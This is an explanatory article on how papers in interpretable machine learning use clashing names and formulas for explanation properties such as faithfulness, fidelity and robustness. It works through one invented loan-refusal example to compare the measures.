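# Inconsistent names for explanation properties in interpretable machine learning, and why they prevent fair comparison

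## What are explanation properties, and how are they turned into numbers?

Interpretable machine learning, which many researchers call explainable AI or XAI, is the study of how to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Many current models have so many internal parameters that nobody can tell from them why a given input led to a given output. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining these outputs, and they judge the explanations by properties such as faithfulness (how accurately an explanation represents what the model does), robustness (how little it changes when the input changes slightly) and complexity (how much effort a reader needs to understand it). To compare methods, researchers turn these properties into numbers, but papers use the same name for different quantities and several names for the same quantity.

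### One refused loan, three kinds of explanation

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a bank that turns down a loan must be able to give the customer a clear reason (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's model $f$ takes an applicant's file $x$ and estimates the probability of repayment, $f(x)$. The file has four features: income, debt, years in the present job, and late payments over the past two years. One applicant has a below-average income of 40,000 dollars and three late payments. The model returns 0.42, and the bank refuses the loan because it requires at least 0.55.

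*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey from Harvard, and *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) divide explanations in nearly the same way.

The bank could provide a small model that a person can read, such as the rule "refuse anyone with two or more late payments and an income under 45,000 dollars". Such a model is called a surrogate model when researchers fit it to imitate a complex one, either everywhere or near one input. A rule or a surrogate makes its own predictions, so anyone can compare them with $f(x)$ and count the disagreements. Sometimes the model in use is itself simple enough to read, and Markus and colleagues hold that its explanation is then faithful by design. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*,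 are less sure, because many supposedly readable models have only one readable part.

The bank could instead give each feature a score for its part in the output: late payments −0.10, income −0.06, debt −0.03, years in the job −0.01. This set of scores is an attribution. A rationale selects the important features (late payments and income) without scoring them. Neither predicts anything by itself. Attributions are common in practice. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 experts who work on explaining language-processing models, and all of them used SHAP or LIME, two methods that score features by altering the input and recording how the output changes.

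Finally, the bank could show the applicant some earlier customers who had similar files and defaulted. Fewer measures exist for these explanations by example, and Markus and colleagues list them among the types that still lacked quantitative evaluation in 2020.

### Removing a feature

An attribution invites an obvious check, which is to take the late payments out of the file and see what the model returns. But the model has four slots and needs a number in each of them. Removing a feature therefore means overwriting it with a stand-in value, the baseline. Subhash and colleagues write $x_0$ for the baseline input and $S$ for the set of features that keep their own values, so that the altered input $x_S$ has the entries

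$$x_S^{(k)} = x^{(k)} \ \text{if } k \in S, \qquad x_S^{(k)} = x_0^{(k)} \ \text{otherwise.}$$

The complement $S^c$ contains all the features not in $S$, and $x_{S^c}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to the baseline and the others unchanged.

Suppose the features of this simple model act independently, each late payment lowers the score by 0.05, and the average applicant has one late payment. If the average applicant is the baseline, replacing this applicant's three late payments with one raises her score from 0.42 to 0.52, and the bank still refuses the loan. If the baseline is zero late payments, her score rises to 0.57 and the bank approves the loan. The choice of baseline therefore changes whether the late payments appear to have decided the outcome, even though the model, applicant and feature are the same.

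The same method works for sets of features. Let $S$ be the rationale (late payments and income), with the average applicant again as the baseline. Keeping only the rationale gives $f(x_S) = 0.46$, and removing it gives $f(x_{S^c}) = 0.58$. Many measures of faithfulness combine outputs like these two in different ways.

When pixels are removed from an image, there is no obvious value to replace them with. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) mentions zeros, mean values and blurring as common replacements, and adds that each assumes the replacement does not break the model. A black patch, for example, may lower the model's confidence because it makes the photograph look unnatural, regardless of what it covers.

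Removal is one form of perturbation, a deliberate change to the input to see how the model or its explanation responds. Another form is changing a value slightly. For example, a researcher might raise the applicant's income by a hundred dollars, generate a new explanation, and check whether late payments still come first. Removal tests usually track the model's output, but this test tracks the explanation, and a large change in it counts against its robustness.

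### From a property to a measure

A property is a quality stated in words, and a measure is the formula or procedure that turns it into a number. Gipiškis and Kurasova make the same distinction but call the measure a "metric". They stress that turning a property into a metric is neither unique nor exact, so several metrics for the same property may lead to different conclusions. Subhash and colleagues observe that many works use "property" and "evaluation metric" as synonyms. They prefer "property" because they ultimately judge an explanation by how well it helps someone do a task.

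The formulas for complexity can differ considerably from its definition in words. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the cognitive effort that an explanation demands of its user, but acknowledge that the formulas measure size in various ways. In the loan case, one could count the four features with a non-zero score, or only the two whose scores have an absolute value above 0.05. Both are reasonable measures of complexity, but neither involves observing a user's effort.

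Some measures involve people. Gipiškis and Kurasova use a scale that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017. At its lower end are "functionally-grounded" evaluations, which a computer can run on the model and the explanation alone. "Human-grounded" evaluations are user studies, and "application-grounded" evaluations test the explanation with domain experts in the setting where they would use it, such as loan officers with real files. According to the eleven surveys that Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed, researchers heavily favour computed evaluations, although studies with people are more informative about real use.

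In a hybrid approach, researchers ask people to mark the important words or image regions once, then compute how well each explanation matches the marks. The resulting number is easy to misread. It measures plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation looks to people or how well it agrees with what they marked. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects that the marks are independent of the model, so agreement with them gives no information about how the model works. Longo and colleagues describe a case that illustrates this, in which an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark that often appeared in the horse pictures. An explanation that highlighted the watermark would be faithful to this classifier but would score badly against human outlines of the horse.

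### Why researchers want properties at all

User studies are expensive, and an explanation that suits one task may be useless for another. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant will act on the explanation, so it should be short and must contain no false positives; if she changes what it names, the output should change. The scientist can use her own knowledge to rule out false positives and is willing to read a long explanation, but a false negative could hide a discovery from her. A team that knows which properties its task requires can compute them for many candidate methods and run user studies only on the promising ones. Subhash and colleagues say that properties "may provide some clues" to usefulness. Only studies with people can establish whether a high score on a given measure goes with a useful explanation.

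Properties also let researchers compare methods in a table, with a row for each method and a column for each measure. To compare rows from different papers, a reader has to assume that columns with the same heading contain the same quantity. Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 expert practitioners, some of whom complained that there was no consensus on how to evaluate explanations, and others that they had no benchmarks for comparing methods. Eleven said that the methods they used did not meet their needs.

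### Two faults and their names

"Completeness" refers to several different quantities. Markus and colleagues report that Leilani Gilpin and her co-authors use it for how accurately an explanation describes the model's behaviour. Markus and colleagues follow a narrower definition by Kulesza and colleagues, under which an explanation is complete if it contains enough information to compute the output for a given input. Whether that information is true is a separate property, called "soundness". Whether a method yields complete explanations therefore depends on which definition the reader uses.

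Subhash and colleagues give robustness as an example of one property with several names. One paper calls it "robustness", another "stability" and a third "fidelity". But "fidelity" more often means faithfulness, so it is also an example of one name used for different properties. Readers can end up comparing unrelated numbers because the properties share a name, or fail to notice that two groups have measured the same property because the names differ.

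Psychologists have had names for both since the 1920s: the jingle fallacy (one word for different things) and the jangle fallacy (different words for one thing). Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, trace the first to Edward Thorndike in 1904 and the second to Truman Kelley in 1927. But Kelley (1927), in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, writes that Thorndike was quoting a Professor Aikins when he spoke of "jingle". The example was "college student", which people treat as a single concept because it always sounds the same, although it covers men and women, part-time and full-time students, and many other groups. Kelley coined "jangle" himself to criticize the habit of treating "intelligence" and "achievement" as two things, when he estimated that tests of the two measured the same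 thing to the extent of 90 per cent.

Kelley accepted that two words may mark a fine distinction. He objected only when people assumed that different-sounding words meant substantially different things. The same allowance should apply to papers on explanations, because "stability" in one paper and "robustness" in another may refer to similar but not identical formulas.

Hanfstingl and colleagues attribute both fallacies to a loose connection between theories and how researchers apply them in studies, which is much the same as the gap between a property and its measure. Naming the fallacies has not eliminated them. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, cite a count of more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures in one database of psychological tests, most of them rarely used.

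### Who raised the complaint

In machine learning, complaints about inconsistent naming began with the name of the field. In a 2018 passage quoted by Madsen and colleagues, Zachary Lipton wrote that "the term interpretability holds no agreed upon meaning", although conference papers used it as if it were a mathematical term. A year earlier, expert witnesses before a committee of the British House of Lords had spoken of transparency, interpretability and explainability, sometimes interchangeably.

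In a December 2020 review, Markus and colleagues repeated Lipton's criticism that researchers use the same term for different meanings and different terms for the same notion. They decided against a systematic literature review because the terminology was too varied and ill-defined for a focused search.

The Harvard survey shifted the complaint from terms to the formulas behind them. Its 2022 workshop version, also titled *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, already stated that papers use the same terms for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity, so nobody could rigorously compare explanation systems. The revised version adds that researchers cannot work out which properties a given context needs. To collect the definitions, Subhash and colleagues went through five years of papers from ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, followed their citations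 and searched for the key terms they found. They then rewrote the formulas in one notation and sorted nearly all of them under four properties.

Later reviews report the same problems. Longo and colleagues listed the use of terms as an open question in 2023, and Gipiškis and Kurasova found both problems across surveys published between 2021 and 2025. The most detailed evidence they cite is a 2024 review by Marek Pawlicki and colleagues, who identified close to a hundred measures. Each review builds on earlier ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent findings would be. The examples of clashing definitions are stronger evidence because anyone can look them up.

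### "Interpretability" and "explainability"

Papers also disagree on how "interpretability" and "explainability" are related. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, treat them as synonyms, partly to avoid excluding work because of the term it uses. The Harvard survey also treats them as synonyms. Markus and colleagues make interpretability one component of explainability, which requires an explanation to be both understandable (interpretability) and faithful. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) ties explainability to the model's internal logic and concludes that an explainable model is always interpretable, but the reverse need not hold.

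Most of the 15 experts whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed between December 2023 and September 2024 would define the two terms the other way round. Ten said that explainability concerns a model's output and decision, regardless of its inner workings, and ten said that interpretability concerns those inner workings. Seven accepted using the words interchangeably. The meaning of "explanation" is also disputed. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) see a gap between what systems produce as explanations and what their users need.

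Dhaini and colleagues also noticed that practitioners used simpler and more consistent terminology than academic researchers did. This is suggestive because researchers write the definitions, but the evidence is limited. The team approached 94 people to get 15 interviews, and the paper gives the number of practitioners as ten in one place and nine in another.

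## What do papers compute when they report faithfulness or fidelity?

The Harvard survey treats "faithfulness" and "fidelity" as two names for one property. The formulas used for the two terms fall into four groups. The first compares a surrogate's predictions with the model's. The second checks whether attributions match the changes in the output when the input changes. The third removes the features that an explanation names and records how far the output falls. The fourth keeps only those features and records how much of the output remains. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight measures in one notation and arrived at nearly the same groups, though they left out surrogates.

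The refused loan can serve as a test case. Since the output to explain is the refusal, let $s(x) = 1 - f(x)$ be the estimated probability that the applicant will not repay. It is 0.58 for her file and 0.38 for the average applicant, who is the baseline. Resetting a single feature to the average lowers $s$ by 0.10 for late payments, 0.06 for income, 0.03 for debt and 0.01 for years in the job. The features act independently, so these drops add up when several features change together. An attribution $\phi$ with these four numbers as its scores therefore describes the model correctly.

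### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

Researchers can measure the faithfulness of a surrogate by averaging the difference between its predictions and the model's. Subhash and colleagues give the general form, which a 2022 paper by Aparna Balagopalan and co-authors took from Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik (1995):

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\,E(x)\big)$$

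Here $E(x)$ is the surrogate's prediction, $\mathcal{X}$ is a set of inputs, and $\mathcal{L}$ is any measure of the difference between two predictions. The calculation does not change the inputs.

Suppose the bank tests its rule about late payments and income on 1,000 past applications, and the rule agrees with the model on 930. One paper might report a fidelity of 0.93, where higher is better, and another an error of 0.07, where lower is better. Himabindu Lakkaraju and co-authors count the disagreements, so they would report 70.

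The score also depends on which inputs are tested. A rule that agrees with the model on 93 per cent of applications may still disagree with it about a particular applicant. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who created SHAP, call an explanation "locally accurate" if it reproduces the model's output at the one input it explains. Such an explanation could fail to match the model on every other application.

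A surrogate can match a model's outputs without reaching them in the same way. If customers who pay late nearly always overdraw their accounts as well, a surrogate that uses only overdrafts could agree with a model that uses only late payments. Its fidelity would be close to perfect, but its explanation of the applicant's result would be false.

### Attributions compared with changes in the output

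An attribution makes no predictions, so researchers need something else to compare it with. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, observe that the true influence of a feature is rarely available. They follow the common practice of removing features and measuring the drop in the probability of the predicted class, and then correlate the drops with the scores:

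$$\underset{i}{\mathrm{corr}}\big(\phi_i,\; s(x)-s(x_{\setminus i})\big)$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with feature $i$ removed. High is good, and 1 is the maximum. The Harvard survey writes the measure as the negative correlation between $\phi_i$ and $s(x_{\setminus i})$. The two forms give the same number, because $s(x)$ is the same for every feature and subtracting from a constant only flips the sign of a correlation.

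Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call this property "faithfulness" and use "fidelity" for something else. Their models first translate the input into a few learned concepts, and "fidelity" means that these concepts preserve the relevant information in the input. They encourage fidelity by training the network to rebuild the input from the concepts. A model could have high fidelity in this sense and still produce misleading relevance scores.

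Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, remove sets of features instead of single ones. They fix the size of the set, $n$, and correlate the summed scores of each set with the drop in the output:

$$\underset{S:\,|S|=n}{\mathrm{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; s(x)-s(x_{S^c})\Big)$$

As in the loan example, $x_{S^c}$ has the features in $S$ set to the baseline. With $n=1$, this is the single-feature correlation again. The loan file has six pairs of features, but an input with 100 features has more than 17 trillion sets of ten. Bhatt and colleagues therefore draw sets at random and acknowledge that the estimate may be inaccurate.

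Some large errors do not lower a correlation. Doubling all four scores in the loan attribution would make late payments appear to add 0.20 to the refusal score instead of 0.10, but the correlation would still be 1. Adding 0.05 to every score would make years in the job look six times as important as they are, but the correlation would again be 1, because every set of the same size gains the same amount.

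Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error. They draw a perturbation $I$ at random, subtract it from the input, and compare the change that the attribution predicts with the change that occurs:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower infidelity is better, and a perfect attribution scores 0. In the loan example, each feature is coded as 1 when it has the applicant's value and 0 when it has the average value, and each perturbation resets one feature. The correct attribution scores 0 and the doubled one scores 0.00365, so infidelity detects the error that the correlation misses.

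The units of the scores must match those of the perturbation. Resetting the late payments from three to one is a perturbation of 2 in the file's own units, so the formula needs the score per late payment, which is 0.05. If a researcher enters the total contribution of 0.10 instead, the predicted change is 0.20. The real change is 0.10, so a correct explanation gets a squared error of 0.01. Yeh and colleagues call scores per unit "local" and total contributions "global", and they advise comparing scores only within each kind.

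Infidelity also depends heavily on which perturbations the researcher chooses. Minimising it is a least-squares problem, and when the matrix below has an inverse, the best attribution is

$$\phi^{*} = \big(\mathbb{E}[II^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(s(x)-s(x-I))\big].$$

Which explanation scores best depends on the distribution of $I$. Yeh and colleagues prove that for tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best explanation approaches the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each feature. When the perturbation sets one feature to zero, the best explanation is occlusion, which scores each feature by the drop in output after its removal. When it sets random sets of features to zero, with certain weights on the sets, the best explanation is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could be added. In the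 last two cases, the match holds after the best explanation's scores are multiplied by the input values. Two papers can therefore both report infidelity but use tests on which different methods are guaranteed to score best.

Yeh and colleagues present these choices as an advantage, since a researcher can pick perturbations that suit the data. For images, they propose removing square patches, because if only a few scattered pixels are missing, their neighbours still contain most of the information.

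Later papers have described and cited these formulas inconsistently. Bhatt and colleagues compute faithfulness as a correlation and credit their definition to Yeh and colleagues, who had replaced that correlation. Yeh and colleagues attribute the correlation to Marco Ancona and colleagues, who also stated a stricter condition, sensitivity-n, which requires the sums to equal the drops exactly. *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023) cites the same work by Ancona and colleagues for the claim that fidelity, "also referred to as faithfulness", mainly concerns agreement with a surrogate.

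The Harvard survey groups infidelity with the surrogate measures because a linear attribution is in effect a small linear model of the area around the input. But the survey's printed formula reverses one of the differences, so the correct score for the late payments would produce an error of $(-0.10-0.10)^2 = 0.04$ instead of zero.

*Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) defines infidelity as Yeh and colleagues do, but interprets a high value as a sign that the explanation changes abruptly when the input changes slightly, which would be a lack of robustness. The formula cannot measure robustness because it uses only the explanation of the original input.

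### Removing the features that an explanation names

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They proposed two measures of faithfulness for rationales. For a rationale $S$, comprehensiveness is the drop in the score of the predicted class after its removal:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x)-s(x_{S^c})$$

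A higher value is better. In the loan case, removing late payments and income lowers $s$ from 0.58 to 0.42, which gives a value of 0.16. Removal is simpler for text, where DeYoung and colleagues delete the words instead of replacing them with a baseline. A negative value means the model became more confident without the rationale, which they consider counter-intuitive if the rationale was the reason for the prediction.

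This formula requires a rationale, so DeYoung and colleagues convert each attribution into one by keeping its highest-scoring words. They keep as many words as people marked on average in that dataset. Human annotations therefore determine how many words the test removes, even though it measures faithfulness. The paper also averages the result over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words to avoid depending on one cut-off.

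They call this average AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, after a measure for images by Wojciech Samek and co-authors. Shanklin and colleagues describe how the original works. It divides an image into squares of nine by nine pixels, replaces the squares with random values from the highest-ranked one down, and averages the drop in the score over all the steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x)-s(x_{S_k^c})\big]$$

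where $S_k$ contains the $k$ highest-ranked squares and $L$ is the number of steps. (With random replacements, each term is an average over many draws.) High is good.

The deletion curve of Vitali Petsiuk and co-authors follows the same procedure, but it sets pixels to zero and averages the remaining scores, so lower is better. If both measures use the same replacements, steps and weights, they add up to $s(x)$. For the loan attribution, with features in place of squares, the remaining scores are 0.58, 0.48, 0.42, 0.39 and 0.38. Their average is 0.45, so AOPC is 0.58 − 0.45 = 0.13.

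PGI, the prediction gap on important features, comes from Chirag Agarwal and co-authors. It adds random noise to the highest-ranked features and averages the absolute change in the output over different numbers of features. A higher value is better. The absolute value matters when a feature counts against the output. Suppose that a long time in her job had lowered this applicant's refusal score by 0.08, but an explanation gave her job as the reason for the refusal. Resetting that feature would raise the refusal score, so comprehensiveness would be −0.08. With an absolute value, the same change would count as 0.08 in the explanation's favour. The Harvard survey adds absolute-value bars to DeYoung and colleagues' formula for comprehensiveness, so its version no longer distinguishes features that support the output from features that count against it.

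All of these measures feed altered inputs to a model that may not have been trained on anything like them. Sara Hooker and co-authors responded with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They remove the highest-ranked share of the pixels from every image, train a new model on the altered images, and record how far its accuracy falls. A large fall counts in the explanation's favor. DeYoung and colleagues say their own averages are similar in concept, except that they reuse the existing model.

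The retrained model is used to the gaps, but its accuracy may not reflect what the original model relied on. If the bank deleted late payments from all its files and trained again, the new model might learn to use overdrafts and refuse the same people. Late payments would then seem unimportant under ROAR, even if the original model had relied on little else. Shanklin and colleagues exclude ROAR because it changes the model itself, while their notation covers a fixed model's responses to different inputs.

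### Keeping only the features that an explanation names

DeYoung and colleagues' other measure keeps the rationale and deletes everything else:

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x)-s(x_{S})$$

This measure is called "sufficiency", but a low value is better, because a high value means that much of the score is lost when only the selected features are kept. "Sufficiency gap" is a clearer name. When only late payments and income are kept, the refusal score falls by 0.04 to 0.54, so the gap is 0.04.

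A gap can be negative when the deleted words had counted against the prediction. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the words that LIME ranked highest had an average gap of −0.154 in the ERASER results. By DeYoung and colleagues' rule, this is better than zero. The Harvard survey again adds absolute-value bars, which would turn an individual gap of −0.154 into 0.154, which is worse than zero.

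The insertion curve, the counterpart of the deletion curve, starts from a blurred copy of the image, restores the pixels from the highest-ranked down, and averages the score, so higher is better. PGU, the prediction gap on unimportant features, adds noise to the features outside the top ranks and averages the absolute change in the prediction, so lower is better. PGU is a milder test than sufficiency because these features keep roughly their original values instead of being removed.

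Researchers who study graph neural networks, which make predictions from networks such as molecules, use "fidelity" for both kinds of test. "Fidelity+" is the drop in the output when the explanation, often a part of the graph, is removed, and higher is better. "Fidelity-" is the drop when only the explanation is kept, and lower is better. These measures closely resemble comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap. Their names also conflict with the older use of "fidelity", since a surrogate has high fidelity when its outputs match the model's, whereas Fidelity+ is high when removing part of the graph changes the output. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, applied different measures of faithfulness to several graph networks that supply their own explanations, and reported limitations in both the networks and the measures.

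The table gives the results for the loan attribution under eight of these measures. For all of them, removing a feature means resetting it to the average applicant's value.

| Measure | Setting | Value | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature correlation | one feature removed at a time | 1 | high |
| Faithfulness correlation | pairs of features removed | 1 | high |
| Infidelity | one feature removed at a time | 0 | low |
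| Comprehensiveness | top two features removed | 0.16 | high |
| AOPC | zero to four features removed | 0.13 | high |
| Deletion curve | zero to four features removed | 0.45 | low |
| Sufficiency gap | top two features kept | 0.04 | low |
| Insertion curve | zero to four features restored | 0.51 | high |

All eight numbers describe the same correct explanation, but only the correlations and infidelity have a fixed value that indicates a perfect explanation. The other measures depend on the model as well as the explanation. Here, comprehensiveness cannot exceed 0.20, the difference between the applicant's score and the average applicant's. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

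### Does comprehensiveness detect false positives or missing features?

Papers that use the same formula may disagree about what it tests. Subhash and colleagues classify comprehensiveness as a check for false positives, unimportant features that an explanation wrongly names. They write that a higher value means the explanation contains fewer of them. DeYoung and colleagues describe comprehensiveness with the question "were all features needed to make a prediction selected?", which concerns features that the explanation leaves out.

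Of the two readings, the loan case supports the one DeYoung and colleagues give of their own measure. Suppose the file also contains a reference number that the model ignores, and someone adds it to the rationale. The test then removes late payments, income and the reference number, and the refusal score still falls by 0.16, so the false positive leaves comprehensiveness unchanged. Leaving out income lowers the value to 0.10, while naming every item in the file would raise it to 0.20, the highest possible value.

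The Harvard survey's reading works better when the size of the rationale is fixed, as it is in the survey's version of the formula, which removes a set proportion of the features. If a rationale must contain exactly two features, including the reference number means leaving out income or late payments. Comprehensiveness falls because of that omission, so the false positive lowers it only by taking the place of a feature that the model uses.

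Comprehensiveness does not detect every omission either. Two other models use only late payments and income. One adds 0.16 to the refusal score only if the applicant has both too many late payments and too low an income, and the other adds 0.16 if she has either. Both features matter in these models and the loan model, so a rationale that names only late payments is incomplete for all three.

| What raises the refusal score | Comprehensiveness, late payments only | Comprehensiveness, both features | Sufficiency gap, late payments only | Sufficiency gap, both features |
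|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature separately | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Only the two together | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Either one | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

When the model needs both features, removing either one cancels the whole increase, so the incomplete rationale has the same comprehensiveness as the complete one. When either feature is enough, the incomplete rationale has a comprehensiveness of 0, which makes the omission obvious. The sufficiency gap reveals the omission only when the model needs both features. Finding missing features therefore requires both measures, and finding useless ones also requires limiting or penalising the length of the rationale.

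The survey's headings are inconsistent, using both "necessity" and "sufficiency" for tests that remove important features. The survey puts comprehensiveness under "necessity and no false positives", but in the next subsection it puts a correlation-based test that also removes features under "sufficiency and no false positives".

Sufficiency has a similar problem. DeYoung and colleagues ask whether a rationale contains enough signal for the model to reach its prediction. The web page *ERASER*, from Salesforce, where three of them worked, describes sufficiency as the extent to which the model actually used the rationale. But a model may be able to reach the same answer from words that played no special part in its original prediction. On Evidence Inference, a dataset of reports on medical trials, randomly ranked words had an average sufficiency gap of −0.026 in the ERASER results, slightly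 better than the −0.023 for words ranked by attention, the weights that the network gives to words. The negative gap means that, on average, the network was slightly more confident in its prediction when given only the random words than when given the whole report. The words that LIME ranked highest raised its confidence further (−0.128).

### When plausibility passes for faithfulness

Comparing explanations with human annotations measures plausibility, but it can easily look like a test of faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues mention a legitimate version of this comparison. If researchers know in advance that only certain features are relevant to a model, as they might if they built it for the purpose, they can check whether those features get the high scores. Human annotations also list relevant features, but they record the features people would use.

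Researchers usually report agreement with annotations as precision (the share of the words named by the explanation that people also marked), recall (the share of the words marked by people that the explanation also names) or F1, which combines the two. They also use these statistics to report the accuracy of a classifier. A reader who sees that an explanation method has an "accuracy" of 80 per cent may therefore assume that it is right about the model 80 per cent of the time, when the figure measures how well it agrees with annotators.

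DeYoung and colleagues distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, writing that agreement with human rationales does not establish that the model relied on them. Yet they use "comprehensive" for both. They call a human rationale comprehensive if the annotator marked all the supporting evidence, and they say that for datasets with such rationales, recall "evaluates comprehensiveness directly". This comprehensiveness is a form of plausibility. Their formula for comprehensiveness instead measures the drop in the model's score when the explanation's words are removed, and it uses annotations only to set the number of words. An explanation could have perfect recall and a comprehensiveness of zero if the model ignored everything the annotators marked.

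Their 2019 results show how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. They ranked words by attention and by LIME, and compared both rankings with the human marks. Attention matched the marks better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness and the lower sufficiency gap on all seven. On CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, LIME matched the human marks slightly less well than random scores did (0.544 against 0.594, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet its comprehensiveness was about three times as high (0.223 against 0.072). The choice of property can therefore change which method scores better. These results do not prove that LIME is faithful, because the models are old and the comprehensiveness figures have the weaknesses described above.

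ERASER reports only plausibility for another type of model, which first selects a passage and then predicts from that passage alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard these passages as faithful rationales by construction, provided that the selecting and predicting parts are independent, so they score them only against human marks. This reasoning is defensible, but the resulting scores do not measure faithfulness. The premise can also be questioned, because the construction guarantees that the predicting part received only the passage, but does not show which words in it mattered or why the selecting part chose them.

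In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg made the separation between faithfulness and plausibility explicit, reserving "faithfulness" for accuracy about the model's reasoning process. They argued that an evaluation of faithfulness should not use human judgments of explanation quality or human-provided labels, because both measure plausibility. Agreement with annotators, even careful ones, would therefore not count as evidence of faithfulness.

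Jacovi and Goldberg also urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as DeYoung and colleagues note, instead of declaring an explanation faithful or unfaithful. In later work, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, they called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and proposed that an explanation should be faithful to the chain of causes that people take it to describe. On this view, how people understand an explanation determines what it implies about the model, but only the model's behaviour can show whether that is true.

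## What do papers compute when they report sensitivity, robustness, stability or consistency?

A measure of robustness compares the explanations of two nearly identical inputs, whereas a measure of faithfulness compares an explanation with the model. Papers report the result of the robustness comparison as "robustness", "stability", "continuity" or "sensitivity". Several of these words, along with "consistency", also refer to quite different tests, and in some of those a large change is desirable.

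### Change near one input

Yeh and colleagues look for the worst case. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi,x,r)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the explanation of $x$ and $x'$ is the altered input. A low value is good. In the loan example, distances between files need a common scale, so assume that the bank has rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1.

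Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le \epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

This is a local version of the Lipschitz constant, a bound on how steeply a function can change. Bhatt and colleagues also define an average sensitivity, which replaces the maximum with a weighted average over the neighbouring inputs $z$:

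$$\mu_A(x)=\int_{z\in\mathcal{N}_r} D\big(\phi(x),\phi(z)\big)\,P_x(z)\,dz$$

Here $D$ is any distance between explanations, $\mathcal{N}_r$ is the neighbourhood and $P_x$ sets the weights.

These measures can disagree. Suppose the bank tests two explanation methods on ten files at distances of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10 from the applicant's file. Method A's explanation changes by 0.02 for every file. Method B's explanation stays the same for the nine nearest files and changes by 0.10 for the furthest.

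| Measure | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-sensitivity | 0.02 | 0.10 | A |
| Average sensitivity | 0.02 | 0.01 | B |
| Lipschitz ratio | 2 | 1 | B |

Max-sensitivity reflects B's one large change, which the average dilutes. The Lipschitz ratio reflects that A's explanation changes even when the file changes only slightly. Max-sensitivity does not reflect this because it ignores where in the neighbourhood a change occurs. Subhash and colleagues favour the average when the explanation varies smoothly except at a few isolated points, since those points alone would determine a maximum.

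Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity to the ratio because max-sensitivity stays finite when the gradient jumps. In many networks, units switch on abruptly at a threshold, which makes the gradient jump. Two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together, so the ratio has no upper limit.

The reported maximum also depends on how thoroughly researchers search for it. Yeh and colleagues try 50 random points. If an explanation changes abruptly in one per cent of the neighbourhood, 50 random points miss that region about 60 per cent of the time, and the method looks more robust than it is. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use an optimiser that chooses each point based on the results of earlier trials, with 200 trials for most methods and 40 for LIME and SHAP. For one photograph of a dog, it found an altered copy that looks almost identical to the original. The network's probability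 for "bull mastiff" differed by only 0.0001 between the two images, but their gradient explanations were very different.

Even "max sensitivity" has two definitions. Yeh and colleagues consider every point within the radius, whereas Bhatt and colleagues consider only those that are in the dataset and have the same model output as the original. If one applicant just misses a bank's threshold and a slightly richer one passes, the difference between their explanations can raise max sensitivity under the first definition but not under the second, which excludes the pair because their outputs differ.

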